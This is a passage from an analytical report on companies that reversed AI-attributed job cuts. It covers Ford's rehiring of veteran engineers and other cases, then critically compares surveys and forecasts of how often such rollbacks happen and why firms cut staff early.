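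Other reports, including Carscoops' *Ford Asked AI To Build Better Cars, Then Rehired Humans* (2026), follow The Verge in quoting Poon as saying "adjusting" rather than "ingesting". "Adjusting" would mean Ford had changed its requirements, while "ingesting" means it had fed them to software. "Ingesting" fits better with the rest of Poon's explanation. He said AI was only as good as the information used to train it, and that many experienced employees had left before passing on what they knew.

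In their reported remarks, Poon and Kumar Galhotra, the chief operating officer, spoke about automated quality systems in general and didn't identify any specific fault that the AI missed, so it is hard to judge how much of Ford's quality problems the software caused. Those problems included hundreds of defects in the redesigned Super Duty truck launched in 2023, which forced Ford to slow production and inspect finished trucks by hand, at a cost of about $1 billion, according to Carscoops.

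### What the cameras can catch

Ford's best-documented AI quality tool, which WardsAuto (2026) describes, checks whether vehicles are assembled correctly. Ford began working on it with IBM in 2020. An iPhone beside the production line photographs part of each vehicle, such as an electrical connection. A model trained on pictures of good and bad assemblies then classifies it as a pass or fail within moments, so a worker can fix any fault on the spot. Pushing in a loose connector takes about a second at that point, but fixing it can take several hours once the vehicle is complete.

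Ford says the system has carried out 150 million inspections and flagged 400,000 problems that a worker might have missed. That is about one problem for every 375 inspections. The figures don't include false alarms or the faults that the cameras missed.

A system like this compares a vehicle with how it is supposed to look. If the designers chose a connector that will corrode after three winters, every correctly fitted connector will pass. Ford could therefore build that fault into every truck even if the cameras worked perfectly.

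The veteran engineers have no daily production duties. They run mandatory weekly reviews to look for possible failures before a design reaches the factory. They also teach younger engineers, reprogram AI tools and improve the data Ford collects for those tools. Carscoops reports that during early testing of a new version of the Explorer, specialist Samuel Matt and his team found that part of the manual tailgate closure didn't work.

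### Why written requirements are not enough

Institutional knowledge is the unwritten knowledge that experienced staff have about how work is done. Design requirements record what a part must do, but they often leave out why the company set a particular limit or what went wrong before.

Suppose a carmaker requires the plastic clip on a coolant hose to withstand a certain force and temperature. A new clip meets both requirements, so the software that checks designs approves it. But an engineer remembers an earlier truck on which mechanics had to unclip the hose to reach another part, and the clips cracked when the mechanics pushed them back into place. The company solved that problem by moving the hose, so nobody changed the requirements for clips. The engineer therefore knows to ask whether mechanics will need to remove the new clip.

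Collecting more data may not fill the gap, because when an engineer prevents a fault, there is no failure to record. No customer will make a warranty claim for the tailgate fault that Matt's team caught, so a model trained on warranty claims would learn nothing from it. The test report might help, but only if somebody recorded what made the team suspicious and Ford included the report in the training data.

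The engineers can write down some of this knowledge, and Ford is paying them partly to do so. Rosenholtz concludes in *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short* that they have returned temporarily "to train their own replacements", though Ford's statements don't describe the jobs as temporary. Better tools could reduce the need for the engineers, but new materials and software will fail in ways nobody has recorded yet.

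Ford wanted people with deep technical knowledge and enough time and authority to use it. Some of the engineers it brought in came from suppliers and other carmakers, so they may know a great deal about how parts fail but don't remember Ford's own past mistakes. Ford also replaced about two-thirds of the senior leaders in its engineering, supply and manufacturing operations, many of whom presumably had long experience too. Its case therefore supports a narrower lesson than "experience beats AI".

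### Did Ford replace its engineers with AI?

Headlines tell a much simpler story, as in Tom's Guide's *Ford replaced hundreds of engineers with AI* and Bradley's (2026) *Ford Replaced Engineers With AI But Had To Hire Them Back*. The same claim appears in a database of AI incidents run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers After AI Quality Control Failures Lead to Recalls* (2026) states that Ford "replaced experienced engineers" with AI systems and attributes 94 recalls to those systems.

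Carscoops, drawing on the trade paper Automotive News, traces Ford's shortage of expertise to a 2019 restructuring under Jim Hackett, then chief executive, which cut 7,000 jobs to make the company less bureaucratic. Those cuts came before the work with IBM began, so the camera system can't have been the reason for them. Neither Poon nor Galhotra is quoted as saying that Ford dismissed engineers because AI could do their jobs, and The Next Web notes that Poon was vague about why they had left.

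AI may have contributed to later departures, because managers who expect software to catch mistakes have less reason to persuade an expensive specialist to stay. Ford has shed about 5,300 salaried jobs since its employment peaked in 2020.

Some of the engineers had never left. Ford told Rosenholtz's publication, Motor1, that it had added more than 350 specialists "through internal promotions or new talent", but did not mention that some were former employees. In its announcement of the J.D. Power result (Ford, 2026), Ford gave a lower total of roughly 300 veteran engineers, perhaps because it left out the promotions.

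Ford did not say in that announcement that AI had failed, and it has kept expanding its use of AI. The camera system now operates in 33 plants around the world, according to Rogelberg. For the launch of the 2026 Expedition, Ford's Kentucky truck plant had six times as many AI inspection tools as for the previous year's model, along with 203 new inspectors. Ford's rollback was therefore partial. Experienced people regained an important role in checking designs, while AI took on more of the checking in factories.

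### Did the engineers improve quality?

Ford ranked first among mainstream brands in the 2026 J.D. Power study, up from tenth in 2025. The study counts problems in the first 90 days of ownership and drew on 78,514 buyers and lessees, according to J.D. Power's *Connectivity Problems Hamper Major Improvements in New-Vehicle Quality* (2026). The table shows problems per 100 vehicles. Ford's 2025 score is calculated from its reported improvement of 41.

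| | 2025 | 2026 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | 193 | 152 | 41 |
| Industry average | 192 | 175 | 17 |

Ford went from average to well above average in one year. But the whole industry improved by 17 points, so about 40% of Ford's gain might only have matched the industry's improvement. The study also counts features that owners find annoying or hard to use, and better cupholders contributed most to the industry's improvement.

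Ford gained most in infotainment, the screens and software that run navigation, music and phone connections. It beat the industry average there by 11 or 12 points (versions of its announcement differ), about half of its overall lead of 23 points. Ford credited the gain to better software, which it now runs through hundreds of thousands of automated test scenarios. It also set up a separate team of 40 people to prevent software faults. The veteran engineers may have helped with infotainment, but their design reviews are a less obvious explanation for this part of Ford's lead than for its better engines and transmissions.

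Ford made several other changes around the same time. In 2023 it put engineering, manufacturing, supply and quality staff under one leader. It also began involving suppliers earlier, which it says helped cut problems at the launch of new models by 30% in a year, and it now tests vehicles for the equivalent of 15 years of use. Ford's announcement doesn't compare designs that the engineers reviewed with similar designs they didn't review, so their effect can't be separated from that of the other changes.

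The warranty savings have the same weakness. Ford says its warranty costs fell in 2025 and that it expects them to fall again in 2026. Jim Farley, the chief executive, said lower warranty and recall costs were contributing "hundreds and hundreds of millions of dollars". But a carmaker pays for warranty repairs on vehicles it sold over several years, so many of the vehicles that needed repairs in 2025 would have been built before Ford had finished hiring the engineers, and their designs were even older.

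For the same reason, Ford's recalls are poor evidence that the engineers have failed. By late June 2026, Ford had issued 51 recalls covering more than 11 million vehicles that year, more than twice as many recalls as any other carmaker in the United States. Galhotra called recalls a "lagging indicator" and could not say when the number would start to fall. The engineers probably helped, since catching a fault in a design is cheaper than fixing it in a million trucks. How much they helped will be clearer when the vehicles they reviewed have been on the road for several years.

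Tesla made a similar admission eight years earlier. In April 2018, when it was struggling to build enough Model 3 cars, Elon Musk wrote that "excessive automation at Tesla was a mistake" and that humans were "underrated". Tesla had removed a complicated network of conveyor belts that was slowing production. The automation consisted mainly of robots and conveyors, so the episode is weak evidence about AI. Tesla's problem was also easier to notice, because the company could count how many cars it finished each week.

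### Syndio's unexpected resignations

Syndio, which sells software for analysing pay, cut jobs in May 2026 as it became what its chief executive, Maria Colacurcio, calls an "AI-centric technology company". It also gave some of the remaining employees more responsibility and a quota. In *We laid him off. Then we hired him back*, Colacurcio (2026) admits that she expected them to accept the new roles because jobs were harder to find and they would have the chance to earn more.

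Several of the people she had expected to keep resigned within a few months. Jonathan Vidales, a labour economist, had worked at Syndio for five years when he lost his job in the May cuts. In August, he applied for one of the company's new vacancies and was rehired.

Colacurcio does not say that an AI system took over Vidales's work or did it badly, so Syndio's case is not evidence about what AI can do, and one returning employee is a very small rollback. Her account is more useful for what it shows about resignations. A company can't control who resigns after a layoff, and the employees with the best prospects elsewhere are often the ones it most needs to keep. A plan that assumes everyone else will stay underestimates how much institutional knowledge the company will lose.

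Colacurcio's account deserves some trust because she is describing her own mistake. But it also makes her look good as a leader who learned from it, and nobody from the group that resigned gives their side. She still thinks Syndio had to change, but she regrets that it did so before finding out whether its existing staff could learn the new work.

### Block and Meta

Block, the payments company run by Jack Dorsey, is harder to classify. In February 2026 it announced that it was cutting nearly half of its workforce, and Dorsey gave AI as a reason. It is unclear whether Block has since handed enough of that work back to people to count as a rollback. Rehiring a few employees would not prove a rollback, because a company that cuts thousands of jobs at once is likely to lay off some people by mistake, however capable its AI is.

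Meta reportedly dropped a second round of job cuts it had been considering for 2026. That would be a rollback only if Meta had planned to give those employees' work to AI. A company can also cancel cuts because business has improved or the first round saved enough money. Meta was also still planning to automate most of its content review.

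## How common are rollbacks?

Nobody has a reliable count of rollbacks. The most useful survey suggests that about a third of organisations that cut jobs because of AI later restored some of those roles or similar ones. Other published figures range from 5% to 68%, mainly because they measure different things. Most of the firms that produce these figures would benefit if more companies worried that they had cut too many jobs.

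### Who was asked, and about what

The highest figures come from Careerminds, which helps employers manage layoffs. It surveyed 600 HR staff who had made layoffs in the previous year. HRD's *Businesses rush to rehire staff after regretted AI-driven cuts* reports that "two in three" organisations were rehiring, counting all those that had refilled at least a quarter of the roles they cut.

Hong reports that the staffing firm Robert Half put the share at 32% among hiring managers whose organisations had eliminated positions because of AI. The figure appears to come from the midyear survey of more than 2,000 managers behind Robert Half's *Two-thirds of U.S. employers plan to increase hiring in second half* (2026).

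SHL surveyed only workers who had a job at the time, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026). The software firm Orgvue asked business leaders whether they had been right to cut staff, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *'AI correction hires' on the rise as Canadian employers reverse course*. Gartner (2025) asked heads of customer service whether they had cut agents because of AI, but its published results don't cover rehiring.

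Visier's *Layoff Boomerangs* is the only one of the six based on personnel records. Visier sells software for analysing those records, and it looked up how many laid-off employees had returned to the same company.

| Source | Who or what it covered | When | What it counted | Result | What the firm sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careerminds | 600 personnel staff who had made layoffs in the past year | February 2026 | Share of the cut roles that the organisation had refilled | 32.7% had refilled 25–50% of them, and 35.6% more than half | Support for layoffs, workforce-planning software |
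| Robert Half | US hiring managers whose organisations had cut roles because of AI, from a survey of more than 2,000 | Apparently April 2026, published in July | Organisations that later reinstated the same or similar roles | 32% | Recruitment and temporary staff |
| SHL | 1,029 American and 1,007 British workers | June–July 2026 | Workers who said AI had replaced them and the employer had then asked them back | 19.1% in the US, 13% in the UK | Employment tests |
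| Orgvue | More than 1,000 senior business leaders in several countries | 2025 | Leaders who had cut jobs because of AI and thought it was the wrong decision | 39% had cut, and 55% of those called it wrong | Workforce-planning software |
| Gartner | 321 customer service leaders | October 2025 | Leaders who had cut agents because of AI | 20% | Research and advice |
| Visier | Records of 2.4 million employees at 142 large companies | 2018–2024 | Laid-off employees whom the same company rehired | 5.3% | Software for analysing personnel records |

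Results can vary widely with who answers. In another Gartner survey, 80% of 350 executives at companies with at least $1 billion in revenue reported workforce reductions, according to Angelo (2026). That is four times the share of service leaders who had cut agents because of AI. Executives at companies that large can usually identify a reduction somewhere, whereas the service leaders were answering about one department and one cause.

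### Firms, roles and people

Averaging these percentages makes no sense because some are shares of all firms, some are shares of firms that made cuts, and others are shares of workers. An invented example shows how much such figures can differ even when they all describe the same events.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 firms cut ten roles each because of AI. Leaders at 110 of those firms come to think the cuts were a mistake, but only 64 firms restore any roles, 300 in total. They invite 180 former employees back and fill the other roles with new people. Of the 180 invited, 106 return.

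| What a survey might count | Number | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that cut roles because of AI | 200 of 1,000 firms | 20% |
| Firms that regret the cuts | 110 of 200 firms that cut | 55% |
| Firms that restored at least one role | 64 of 200 firms that cut | 32% |
| The same firms as a share of all firms | 64 of 1,000 firms | 6.4% |
| Roles restored | 300 of 2,000 roles | 15% |
| Former employees invited back | 180 of 2,000 people | 9% |
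| Former employees who returned | 106 of 2,000 people | 5.3% |

A reporter could truthfully write that 55% of these firms regret their cuts, or that only about 5% of the people who lost their jobs got them back. The example uses the main results from Gartner, Orgvue, Robert Half and Visier, so those four could all be right at once. The results from Careerminds and SHL don't fit the example and need more explanation.

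Robert Half's own publicity gives two different denominators for its rollback figure. *Navigating the AI era* says that 3 in 10 of those "who eliminated positions after implementing AI" have since added them back. *The AI hiring paradox* says that "3 in 10 employers" eliminated positions and later restored them. In the invented example, the first statement would describe about 60 firms and the second 300, more than the number that made any cuts. Hong's account supports the first version.

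The surveys also differ in how closely they tie the cuts to AI. "After implementing AI" could cover any layoff that followed a company's adoption of AI, whatever its cause. IBISWorld's *The Doorman Fallacy* reports the same 32% for roles eliminated "primarily due to AI", which is a much stricter test.

### A third or two-thirds?

Careerminds and Robert Half both tried to measure how many employers brought back roles they had cut. Robert Half's figure is 32%, which includes employers that restored even one role. Careerminds' figure is 68%, although it counts only employers that said they had refilled at least a quarter of the roles. If the samples were alike, the stricter threshold should have produced a lower figure.

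The most likely explanation is that Careerminds surveyed a different group. Its announcement, which Innovative Human Capital reproduces, describes the respondents as "HR leaders who have made layoffs in the past 12 months" and dates the survey to 12 to 14 February. But The HR Digest describes them as people who had conducted AI-led layoffs. If some had laid people off for other reasons, such as a bad quarter, much of the rehiring may have had nothing to do with AI.

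The speed of the rehiring would fit that explanation. According to People Matters, 52.1% of the respondents said their organisations had rehired for eliminated roles within six months. That is little time to introduce an AI system, find that it doesn't work and recruit people again, but a company that cut jobs before its system was ready could rehire that quickly.

If the Careerminds figures are right, the average organisation in its survey had restored at least 26% of the roles it cut. This minimum assumes that organisations in the 25–50% group restored a quarter of those roles, those in the top group restored half, and the rest restored none. The 26% minimum is nearly five times Visier's 5.3%, but the two figures could be consistent because a company can refill a role with someone new.

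Careerminds has weaker evidence of regret than of rehiring. The "regret" in many headlines seems to come from the 91.6% of respondents who, according to Rework, would approach AI-driven redundancies differently. That group could include managers who were happy with the cuts but would have given staff more notice. Careerminds also says that Klarna's chief executive "started rehiring those roles" after headcount fell by about 2,000, but Klarna mostly recruited freelancers for work that outside suppliers had been doing.

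Robert Half's 32% is more believable because it applies to a clearly defined group and is consistent with the firm's other results. The firm also surveyed 1,365 hiring managers in Canada. Among those whose organisations had cut positions after implementing AI, 34% had since restored the same or very similar ones. These results are not independent of each other, since the same company asked much the same question.

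TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) gives a slightly earlier Robert Half figure of 29% for the United States. TechSpot and IBISWorld both put the share in finance at 44%, so the 29% and IBISWorld's 32% may come from a single survey. TechSpot overstates the finding by describing the 29% as a share of all the companies surveyed and by saying they had rehired for exactly the same roles.

Managers can interpret "same or similar" loosely. Deborah Bottineau, a managing director at Robert Half, said in HRD's *How can employers gain trust of workers rehired after AI layoffs?* that many of the restored positions emphasized AI skills more and that some were broader than before. A company that cut a bookkeeper and later hired an analyst to check an AI system's accounts might answer yes. The hire could be a rollback if the analyst does work the system was supposed to do alone, or it could be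 a new job.

Managers also gave more than one reason for bringing roles back, and 38% of those in Canada named increased business demand. Some of them may have had no complaint about the AI, so the 32% is probably too high an estimate of how many organisations handed work back because automation had failed. The figure also excludes later reversals, and some organisations that had cut jobs only months before the survey may still restore them.

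### Did employers ask 30 million Americans to come back?

SHL's figure cannot be right if taken literally. The United States has roughly 160 million employed people, so 19.1% would be about 30 million, but Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 54,836 announced job cuts attributed to AI in 2025 and 121,401 in the first ten months of 2026.

Its total from 2023 to the end of 2025 was 71,825, according to HRD's *When AI redundancies backfire*. Adding the cuts from 2026 brings the total to 193,226. If SHL's figures were right, employers would have asked back nearly 160 people for every job cut they announced and attributed to AI. The ratio would be even higher without the cuts announced after SHL finished its survey in July.

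Challenger's count misses a lot. It relies on announcements, so it can miss small firms that quietly let a few people go. It also leaves out companies that shrink by not replacing people who leave, as Klarna did, and contractors who lose work when a client automates. Some employers also give a different reason for cuts that AI made possible.

Other errors make the count too high. Companies announce layoffs that they later reduce or cancel, and some may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. But if the true number of AI layoffs were ten times Challenger's total, it would still be under 2 million, or about 1.2% of employed Americans. Even if every laid-off worker had been invited back, Challenger would have to be missing more than 99% of AI layoffs for SHL's figure of 30 million to be right.

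Challenger's totals for all job cuts, whatever the reason, are also far too small, at about 1.9 million for the first eleven months of 2025 and 2026 combined.

SmarterArticles describes 197 of SHL's 1,029 American respondents as having been "laid off or replaced by AI" and then asked back. If the question was that broad, some who answered yes may have been thinking of an ordinary layoff. In April 2020, at the start of the pandemic, about 18 million Americans were on temporary layoff, and many later returned to the same employer. Others who answered yes may have lost a shift or a task to software rather than a whole job.

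Careless answers probably contributed too. People who rush through an online survey will sometimes say yes to almost anything, and their answers distort the result most when the true rate is tiny. If one worker in 1,000 had been through this, SHL should have found about one in its American sample. The 24% rate among workers aged 18 to 24 is also suspicious, because careless answers to online surveys tend to be more common among young people. However, young workers also hold many of the jobs that companies automate first.

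Sampling error is too small to explain why the 19% figure is so high. SmarterArticles reports that CNBC gave the survey a margin of error of 5%, which would lower the figure only to 14% of American workers, or more than 20 million people. SHL's finding that 52% of respondents had encountered "AI rebounding" is even less useful as a measure of rehiring, because it includes people who had only heard about it.

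Some coverage made SHL's figure more plausible by changing what it meant. The headline on Hong's article was "Nearly 20% of U.S. workers replaced by AI are being asked back", but the article correctly gives 19.1% as a share of all American respondents. If employers had asked back 19.1% of the people in Challenger's count, that would be about 37,000 people, roughly 1/800 of the number implied by a share of all respondents.

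### Companies rehired people before AI

Visier's figure is the most accurate of the six because it doesn't depend on anyone's memory or opinion. But it covers rehiring after layoffs of every kind, not AI rollbacks specifically. Briefly's *Here are the workers who are most likely to 'boomerang' back* describes it as the share of people rehired within 15 months, based on data from 2018 to 2024. Most of those layoffs happened before large numbers of employers began naming AI as a reason.

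The 5.3% is more useful as a baseline. Even before generative AI, companies laid people off, found they needed some of them, and rehired them. At that rate, employers would rehire about 10,000 of the 193,226 people in Challenger's count even if AI made no difference. A few rehires after an AI-attributed layoff are therefore not enough to show that the AI failed.

Axios' *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking* (2025) has a stronger headline than Visier's data can support. The rehiring rate had been fairly stable since 2018 and had recently risen a little. Andrea Derler, a principal at Visier, told Axios it was hard to tell what was driving the increase.

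Visier's method also misses many rollbacks. If a company restores 50 roles and fills them with new employees, or sends the work to contractors abroad, its rehiring rate stays at zero. Few of the best-known cases would have shown up clearly in its data. Commonwealth Bank cancelled its cuts before the staff left, Klarna's agents worked for other companies, and Ford's veteran engineers included people it had promoted and people from suppliers.

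### What the forecasts rest on

Several of the most quoted numbers are predictions. For example, TechSpot's subheading says researchers have found that "up to 50%" of these companies are rehiring or having second thoughts. But the article's figures of about half are forecasts by Gartner and Forrester, and the survey results it describes are closer to a third.

In February 2026, Gartner forecast that half of the companies that attributed cuts to AI would rehire by 2027. The only data in its announcement came from the October 2025 survey, in which about 64 service leaders had cut agents because of AI. Gartner didn't report whether any of them had started to rehire. It supported the forecast with its analysts' view that AI was not yet mature enough to replace human agents, which may have become less true since then.

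This forecast will also be hard to check because Gartner expects the new jobs to have different titles, so somebody would have to decide which ones count. In the October 2025 survey, 42% of organisations were hiring specialists such as designers of AI conversations. Those jobs exist because of the automation, and counting them as restored service roles could make the forecast seem correct when it isn't.

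Gartner has since predicted that by 2029 employers will rehire 30% of the employees they replaced with AI. Dhruvaraj (2026) reported the forecast in September in *30% of AI-displaced workers may need to be rehired by 2029*, and Gartner (2026) repeated it in October with a condition in the headline, "if Organisations Don't Overhaul Workforce Planning". The supporting data came from 297 heads of personnel, and only 19% of their organisations had effective workforce planning. That may be a reason to expect mistakes, but it can't show how many workers will be rehired.

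According to SmarterArticles, Gartner analyst Tori Paulman told Computerworld that the 30% was an average and that the figure was closer to 40% for large enterprises. Both figures are several times higher than Visier's rate, though Gartner's forecast allows more time and covers only people replaced by AI. The forecast doesn't conflict with the earlier prediction about half of companies, because a company that replaces 100 people and rehires one counts fully towards that prediction but very little towards the 30%.

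Forrester forecast that employers would quietly reverse half of all AI-attributed layoffs. According to Recruiting News Network, its analysts based this on a survey in which 55% of employers regretted such layoffs. Orgvue reported the same percentage, and Forrester may have been using Orgvue's result. If so, articles that present the two as separate evidence, as Forkast does, count one survey twice. Forkast also raises Forrester's "half" to "over half".

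Regret is a poor basis for this forecast. A leader may regret a layoff because it damaged morale, or because the company chose the wrong people, and still not plan to restore the jobs. Others may want to rehire but lack the money. Orgvue's results suggest that about 21% of all the leaders it surveyed had made AI-related cuts and regretted them, so at most that share could have reversed cuts out of regret.

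### A plausible range

Surveys have found that between three in ten and two-thirds of employers that cut jobs because of AI later restored some of the roles. The lower end of that range is more reliable, because Careerminds, the source of the higher figure, may have included layoffs that had nothing to do with AI. Robert Half's figures show that about two-thirds of organisations that cut jobs because of AI had not reversed any of the cuts by mid-2026.

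The share of all employers that restored roles is much smaller, but it can only be estimated roughly, by combining surveys of different groups. If between 20% and 39% of employers made AI-related cuts, as Gartner and Orgvue found in their samples, and a third of those restored some roles, then between 7% and 13% of all employers did so. Using Careerminds' figure of 68% instead of a third gives a range of 14% to 27%. Neither range includes companies that handed work back without having cut any jobs.

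The share of workers who got their old jobs back is the least certain figure. It could be close to Visier's 5.3% or well above it, and no one has published a count that tracks people who lost their jobs to AI. The number of roles restored could be several times the number of people rehired.

While rollbacks were making news, job cuts attributed to AI rose to more than twice the previous year's level. Employers announced an average of about 17,500 such cuts a month through May, based on the total Forkast gives, then fewer than 7,000 a month from June to October and about 21,000 in November.

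Similarly, in an S&P Global survey, the worldwide share of private firms reporting that AI had reduced jobs over the past 12 months was 5 percentage points higher than the share reporting that it had added them. Bussewitz's Associated Press article, which described the "AI boomerang" as a trend, also listed Microsoft, Barclays and the supermarket chain Kroger among the latest companies to announce AI-related cuts.

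## Why do companies automate before a system is ready?

Many executives cut jobs because of what they expect AI to do soon, before it has done the work at their own company. Pressure from senior management and fear of losing ground to rivals encourage them to cut early. Investors, on average, have not rewarded them for it. But cutting early can be a reasonable risk if the system is likely to work or if failure would do little harm, so a rollback doesn't by itself prove that a company made a bad decision.

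### Orders from above

In an October 2025 survey of 321 customer service leaders, 91% said their executives were pressing them to implement AI (Gartner, 2026). Executives can see at once whether a chatbot is running, but judging whether it solves customers' problems takes months of data on repeat contacts. A manager under pressure can therefore satisfy executives by launching a chatbot long before anyone knows whether it works.

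Leaders can face pressure to implement AI without being pressed to cut staff. Only a fifth of these leaders had made AI-related cuts, while nearly 80% of organisations planned to move at least some agents into new roles and 84% of leaders planned to add new skills to the agent's job. The question also doesn't distinguish a mild suggestion from an order.

Setting a savings target before any trial would be dangerous, because the budget would already assume that the system works. Data on how many companies do this are hard to find. Klarna has come closest to admitting it, when its chief executive said that the company had given cost too much weight in organising its customer service.

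### Fear of falling behind

IBM (2025) surveyed 2,000 chief executives, and 64% said the risk of falling behind led them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood the value. But 37% thought it better to be "fast and wrong" than "right and slow" when adopting technology, so at least 27% invested early without believing that speed was worth the mistakes.

CEOs had plenty of evidence that AI projects often disappoint. In IBM's *2025 CEO study*, they reported that only 25% of their AI initiatives had delivered the expected return over the previous few years, and 16% had spread across the whole company. Yet 66% of those in Britain and Ireland felt they had to take more risks than their rivals to stay ahead. Each CEO who acts on that belief gives rivals a reason to take more risks too.

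The survey is weaker evidence about job cuts. The phrase "some technologies" covers more than AI, and a company can invest in AI without replacing anyone. About two-thirds of the chief executives also said they chose AI projects for their expected return, so many were at least trying to be selective. IBM sells AI and has an interest in telling executives that their competitors are moving fast.

The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell offered a general explanation for this kind of behaviour in 1983. They argued that managers who are unsure what works copy organisations that seem successful, and that whole industries can adopt a practice this way even if it doesn't make them more efficient. Copying takes less effort than working out what to do, and it is safer for the manager, who can point out after a failure that everyone else was doing the same.

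Copying other companies works badly if their successes are easier to see than their failures. Klarna's first results, for example, were widely reported in early 2024, when its chatbot had only just launched, so any company that copied Klarna then was relying on a forecast.

### Cutting jobs on a forecast

In *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential*, Davenport and Srinivasan (2026) use a survey of executives to argue that companies are cutting staff in anticipation of what AI might soon do. Custers reports in *You Cannot Replace the Wisdom You Have Already Fired* that 60% of the 1,006 executives surveyed had reduced headcount in anticipation of AI's effects, while 2% had made large layoffs because of AI already in use.

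The two figures Custers contrasts aren't directly comparable, because the 60% appears to include reductions of any size and the 2% only large ones. Cuts based on expectations are probably more common than cuts based on results, but not by a factor of 30. HCAMag's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential* reports that Davenport and Srinivasan advise companies not to base staffing decisions, including hiring freezes, on AI potential "that hasn't been proven yet".

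Companies find it hard to wait for proof that a system works because they plan their staffing well ahead. Suppose a company loses 10% of its staff each year through resignations and retirements. To shrink by about a fifth without layoffs, it has to stop replacing people two years in advance. If it waits for proof, it may have to make layoffs that an earlier hiring freeze would have avoided.

Forecasts of how much AI will reduce headcount have been poor. In 2025, 32% of respondents to a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey expected AI to reduce their organisation's headcount within a year. In 2026 only 14% reported that it had, according to McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*. The share expecting a reduction in the coming year has nevertheless risen to 39%.

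McKinsey's numbers also suggest that many companies expect a reduction but hold off on making it. If the two groups of respondents were similar, more than half of the organisations that expected a reduction didn't make one. The 14% is hard to reconcile with Davenport and Srinivasan's 60%, although executives might not regard a cut made in anticipation of AI as a reduction "due to AI". Forecasts that were too high in 2025 may be closer to the truth now, because AI has improved a great deal since then.

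In a survey of finance chiefs by Duke University and two regional Federal Reserve banks, 44% of firms planned some AI-related job cuts in 2026, but the researchers estimated that these would remove about 502,000 jobs, or 0.4% of all US jobs, Fortune (2026) reports. They also found that companies perceived larger productivity gains from AI than they had made. A company that overestimates its gains will tend to cut too many people, but the researchers think the gap probably reflects a delay, in which case some of these companies are acting on gains that will come later.

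Tim Walsh, who runs the accounting and consulting firm KPMG in the United States, says in Axios' *More CEOs envision hiring than firing due to AI, CEO survey finds* (2026) that most companies can't yet see a return on their AI because it takes time to change how they have worked for many years. A forecast can therefore be right about what AI can do but wrong about when a company will be able to use it. For instance, a model may be able to process refunds months before anyone has connected it to the payment system and decided which refunds it may approve.

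Gizmodo's *99% of CEOs Expect AI-Driven Layoffs in the Next Two Years* reports on a survey by the consulting firm Mercer. Almost all the executives expected layoffs, but only 32% thought their workforce could combine human and machine work in the best way. If the executives are right, most companies expect to make cuts before they have worked out how the remaining staff will use the technology. The layoff figure is too crude to show how large those cuts would be, because an executive who expects to lose three people in one department would give the same answer as one who plans to halve the workforce.

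### Do investors reward early cuts?

Public companies have an extra reason to hurry. *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (Ma, 2026) describes research on hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs by US public companies over five years. As companies announced more AI investments, they also announced more job cuts caused by AI. Ma, a business professor at the University of Pittsburgh, argues that managers who have spent heavily on AI need to show a return, and that cutting payroll is a quick way to do it. Some of the companies cut jobs first to free up money for AI.

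Managers who hope these layoff announcements will raise the share price are usually disappointed. Ma and colleagues found that the average price reaction was close to zero, and that more than half of the announcements produced a fall or almost no change.

Goldman Sachs analysts found in 2025 that companies' shares fell by an average of 2% when they gave a harmless-sounding reason for layoffs, such as restructuring driven by automation (Clifford, 2025, *Goldman Sachs expects layoffs to keep rising*). Investors used to welcome such layoffs, but the analysts concluded that they no longer believed the companies' explanations.

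Block is a notable exception. Its shares rose 25% in after-hours trading when it announced that it would cut more than 4,000 jobs, according to Reuters' *Jack Dorsey’s Block to cut nearly half its workforce in AI overhaul* (2026). Investors may have been reacting more to the size of the saving than to the AI. But executives are more likely to remember a 25% jump than an average change of zero, so Block's example could lead other companies to make cuts that won't have the same effect.

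The broadcaster CNBC looked at 23 companies in the S&P 500 share index that had linked layoffs to AI. On 15 May 2026, 13 of them were trading below their price on the day of the announcement, by an average of about 25%, according to Briefs' *Most S&P 500 Companies That Cut Jobs For AI* (2026). This widely repeated count seems to show that investors punish AI layoffs severely. The headline of TechNews' *「AI 降本」淪票房毒藥* (2026), a Taiwanese report on the count, presents the result as a backlash against the layoffs.

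The count doesn't support that conclusion. The 25% excludes the ten companies whose shares had not fallen, and a share price weeks or months later also reflects everything else that has happened to the company. If every share had an even chance of rising or falling, 13 or more of the 23 would be down about a third of the time. CNBC's numbers are therefore consistent with Ma's average of zero.

Attributing job cuts to AI might still help a company by softening the usual fall in its share price. A study co-written by the economist Eve Caroli found that announcements of job cuts in general cause significant losses in a company's market value, so a company would benefit if cuts attributed to AI left its share price unchanged. However, the studies cover different companies and periods, and Goldman's result suggests the opposite. The evidence that early cuts don't reliably raise share prices is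 stronger than the evidence about what managers believed when they made them.

### AI as the stated reason

Some companies attribute job cuts to AI when they are making them for other reasons, a practice known as "AI washing". According to *Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* (2026), presenting cuts as part of an AI strategy makes a company look as though it is planning ahead rather than struggling. The paper cites press reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has acknowledged that technology executives often do this. Altman has an interest in AI not being blamed for job losses, but he also talks to many of these executives.

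The companies' finances provide stronger evidence. Goldman's analysts found that capital spending, debt and interest costs grew faster, and profits grew more slowly, at companies with recent layoffs than at comparable companies in the same industries. Many of them therefore had an ordinary reason to save money. That doesn't prove they had no use for AI, and some of the extra spending and debt may have paid for it.

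Most of the executives Gartner surveyed at large companies reported workforce reductions. Angelo writes that companies had cut jobs whether or not their autonomous technology was producing returns. Companies with high returns cut staff at about the same rate as those with poor or negative returns, according to Hale in *Workforce reductions may create budget room, but they do not create return*.

If successful AI were causing the cuts, companies with high returns should have cut jobs more often. The equal rates suggest that many companies had other reasons. But the rates would also be equal if companies had cut jobs before knowing their returns, so Gartner's result doesn't show whether the cuts reflect AI washing or honest optimism.

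In other cases AI does cause the job cuts, but the company never expected it to do the work of the people who left. Bussewitz notes that some recent cuts were meant to free up money for developing and deploying AI. A company that cuts its events team to pay for computing power has not automated events, so hiring an events manager later is a change in spending rather than a rollback of automation.

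AI washing can make ordinary rehiring look like a rollback. For example, a software company might lay off 100 people because its interest payments have risen, but tell investors that AI has made it more efficient. If sales recover a year later and it hires 40 people for similar jobs, a survey would record that the company cut jobs because of AI and then restored some of them, although no AI system had done any of the work.

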